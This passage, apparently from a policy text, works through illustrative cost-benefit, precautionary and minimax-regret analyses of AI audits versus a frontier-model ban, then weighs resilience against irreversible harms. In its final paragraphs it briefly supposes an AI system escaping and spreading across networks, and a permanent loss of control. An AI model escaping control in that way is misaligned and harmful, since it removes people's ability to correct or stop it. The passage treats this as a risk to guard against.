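A government may have to decide while experts still disagree about how likely a disaster is. Suppose serious estimates of the probability of an AI disaster within ten years range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and the disaster would kill 10 million people. The government is considering a rule that independent auditors must examine every frontier model before release. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, found that 62 to 87 per cent agreed that such audits would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk, and 98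 per cent considered them technically feasible.

The survey doesn't measure how much risk audits would remove, so these figures are invented. Audits cost $20 billion over ten years, including the cost of delays, and prevent one disaster in twenty. A ten-year ban on new frontier models would cost $5 trillion and prevent nine disasters in ten. The government is willing to pay $10 million to prevent a death. The table shows the value of the deaths prevented minus the cost.

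| Policy | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No action | $0 | $0 |
| Audits | −$15 billion | +$480 billion |
| Ten-year ban | −$4.91 trillion | +$4 trillion |

A government that maximises expected value does nothing if it believes the low estimate of 0.1 per cent, and imposes the ban if it believes the high estimate of 10 per cent. Audits cost more than they are worth at the low estimate. At the high estimate they are much better than doing nothing, but worse than the ban. If the government finds both estimates equally credible, it should use their average, 5.05 per cent. Audits then have an expected net benefit of $232.5 billion, and the ban has an expected net loss of $455 billion.

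Audits remain worthwhile as long as the government gives the high estimate a weight of at least 3 per cent. Supporters of this rule think the government should take seriously a small chance that the risk is large. But the rule gives alarming forecasts a lot of influence. The government also has to decide how much weight each forecaster deserves, which is hard when none has a track record on such disasters.

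**Precaution.** The mild form of the precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay reasonable measures against serious harm. A government that follows it would probably require audits under either estimate, since $20 billion over ten years is affordable. The EU's Code endorses precaution where scientists can't yet fully assess a risk, but applies it only by saying that companies should consider trends in AI development and adoption when they look for risks.

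The strong form is to avoid the worst outcome whatever the cost. It favours the ban over audits at both estimates, even though at the low estimate of 0.1 per cent the ban would cost about $556 million for each death it prevented. It is also hard to apply when every option could end badly. At the low estimate, the ban prevents 9,000 expected deaths, but if new models would have led to medicines that saved a million lives in those ten years, a cautious government would have good reason to reject the ban.

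**Measures that work under most views.** Another approach is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between a policy's result and the best result available. Doing nothing has a regret of $4 trillion if the high estimate is correct, because the ban would have gained that much. The ban has a regret of $4.91 trillion if the low estimate is correct. The largest regret for audits is $3.52 trillion, so under this rule the government would choose audits and would not have to decide between the estimates of 0.1 and 10 per cent.

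The result depends on which options and costs the government includes. If the ban cost $4 trillion instead of $5 trillion, it would have the smallest maximum regret. A stricter version of this approach accepts only measures that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. Audits meet that test if they also prevent at least $2 billion a year in ordinary losses, for instance by finding security flaws that thieves would have used.

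The result changes if the disaster is extinction. With 8 billion deaths, audits prevent 400,000 expected deaths even at a probability of 0.1 per cent, and the ban prevents 7.2 million. Expected value then favours the ban at both estimates, despite the hundredfold difference between them. The remaining dispute is about whether a government should spend trillions of dollars because of a small chance of something that has never happened.

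### Resilience, and harms that allow no recovery

Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy and favour resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that it does less damage. Governments can fix vulnerable software, improve disease detection and support the institutions people rely on in a crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would make society less resilient, because a flaw in one widely used system could affect everyone.

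Investing in resilience is most attractive where AI adds to a danger that already exists. Suppose better vaccine production would reduce the deaths in any pandemic by a fifth, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a natural pandemic that kills 10 million people in the next decade. The investment prevents 200,000 expected deaths even if AI never causes a pandemic. The risk of an AI-assisted pandemic of the same size raises that figure by 2,000 if its chance is 0.1 per cent, or by 200,000 if its chance is 10 per cent. At $10 million for each death prevented, the government should be willing to spend up to $2 trillion for the natural risk alone.

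The reply is that some harms allow no recovery. Resilience depends on survivors who can repair the damage and learn from it. Extinction would leave no survivors, and a permanent loss of control over AI or a dictatorship that nobody could remove would leave survivors without the power to repair the damage. Even a very resilient society could eventually fail to recover if it faced enough shocks.

Resilience can still help against existential risks if the disaster develops in stages. Secure computer networks might stop an escaped AI system from spreading, and courts that can operate without AI might resist a seizure of power. But these defences have to work before the loss becomes permanent. A government can improve its hospitals and computer networks without agreeing on how likely a disaster is, but it cannot rely on recovering from a mistake that ends its ability to recover. To prevent such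 mistakes, it has to set a limit or prohibit specific actions beforehand, even though its estimates of the risk are poor.
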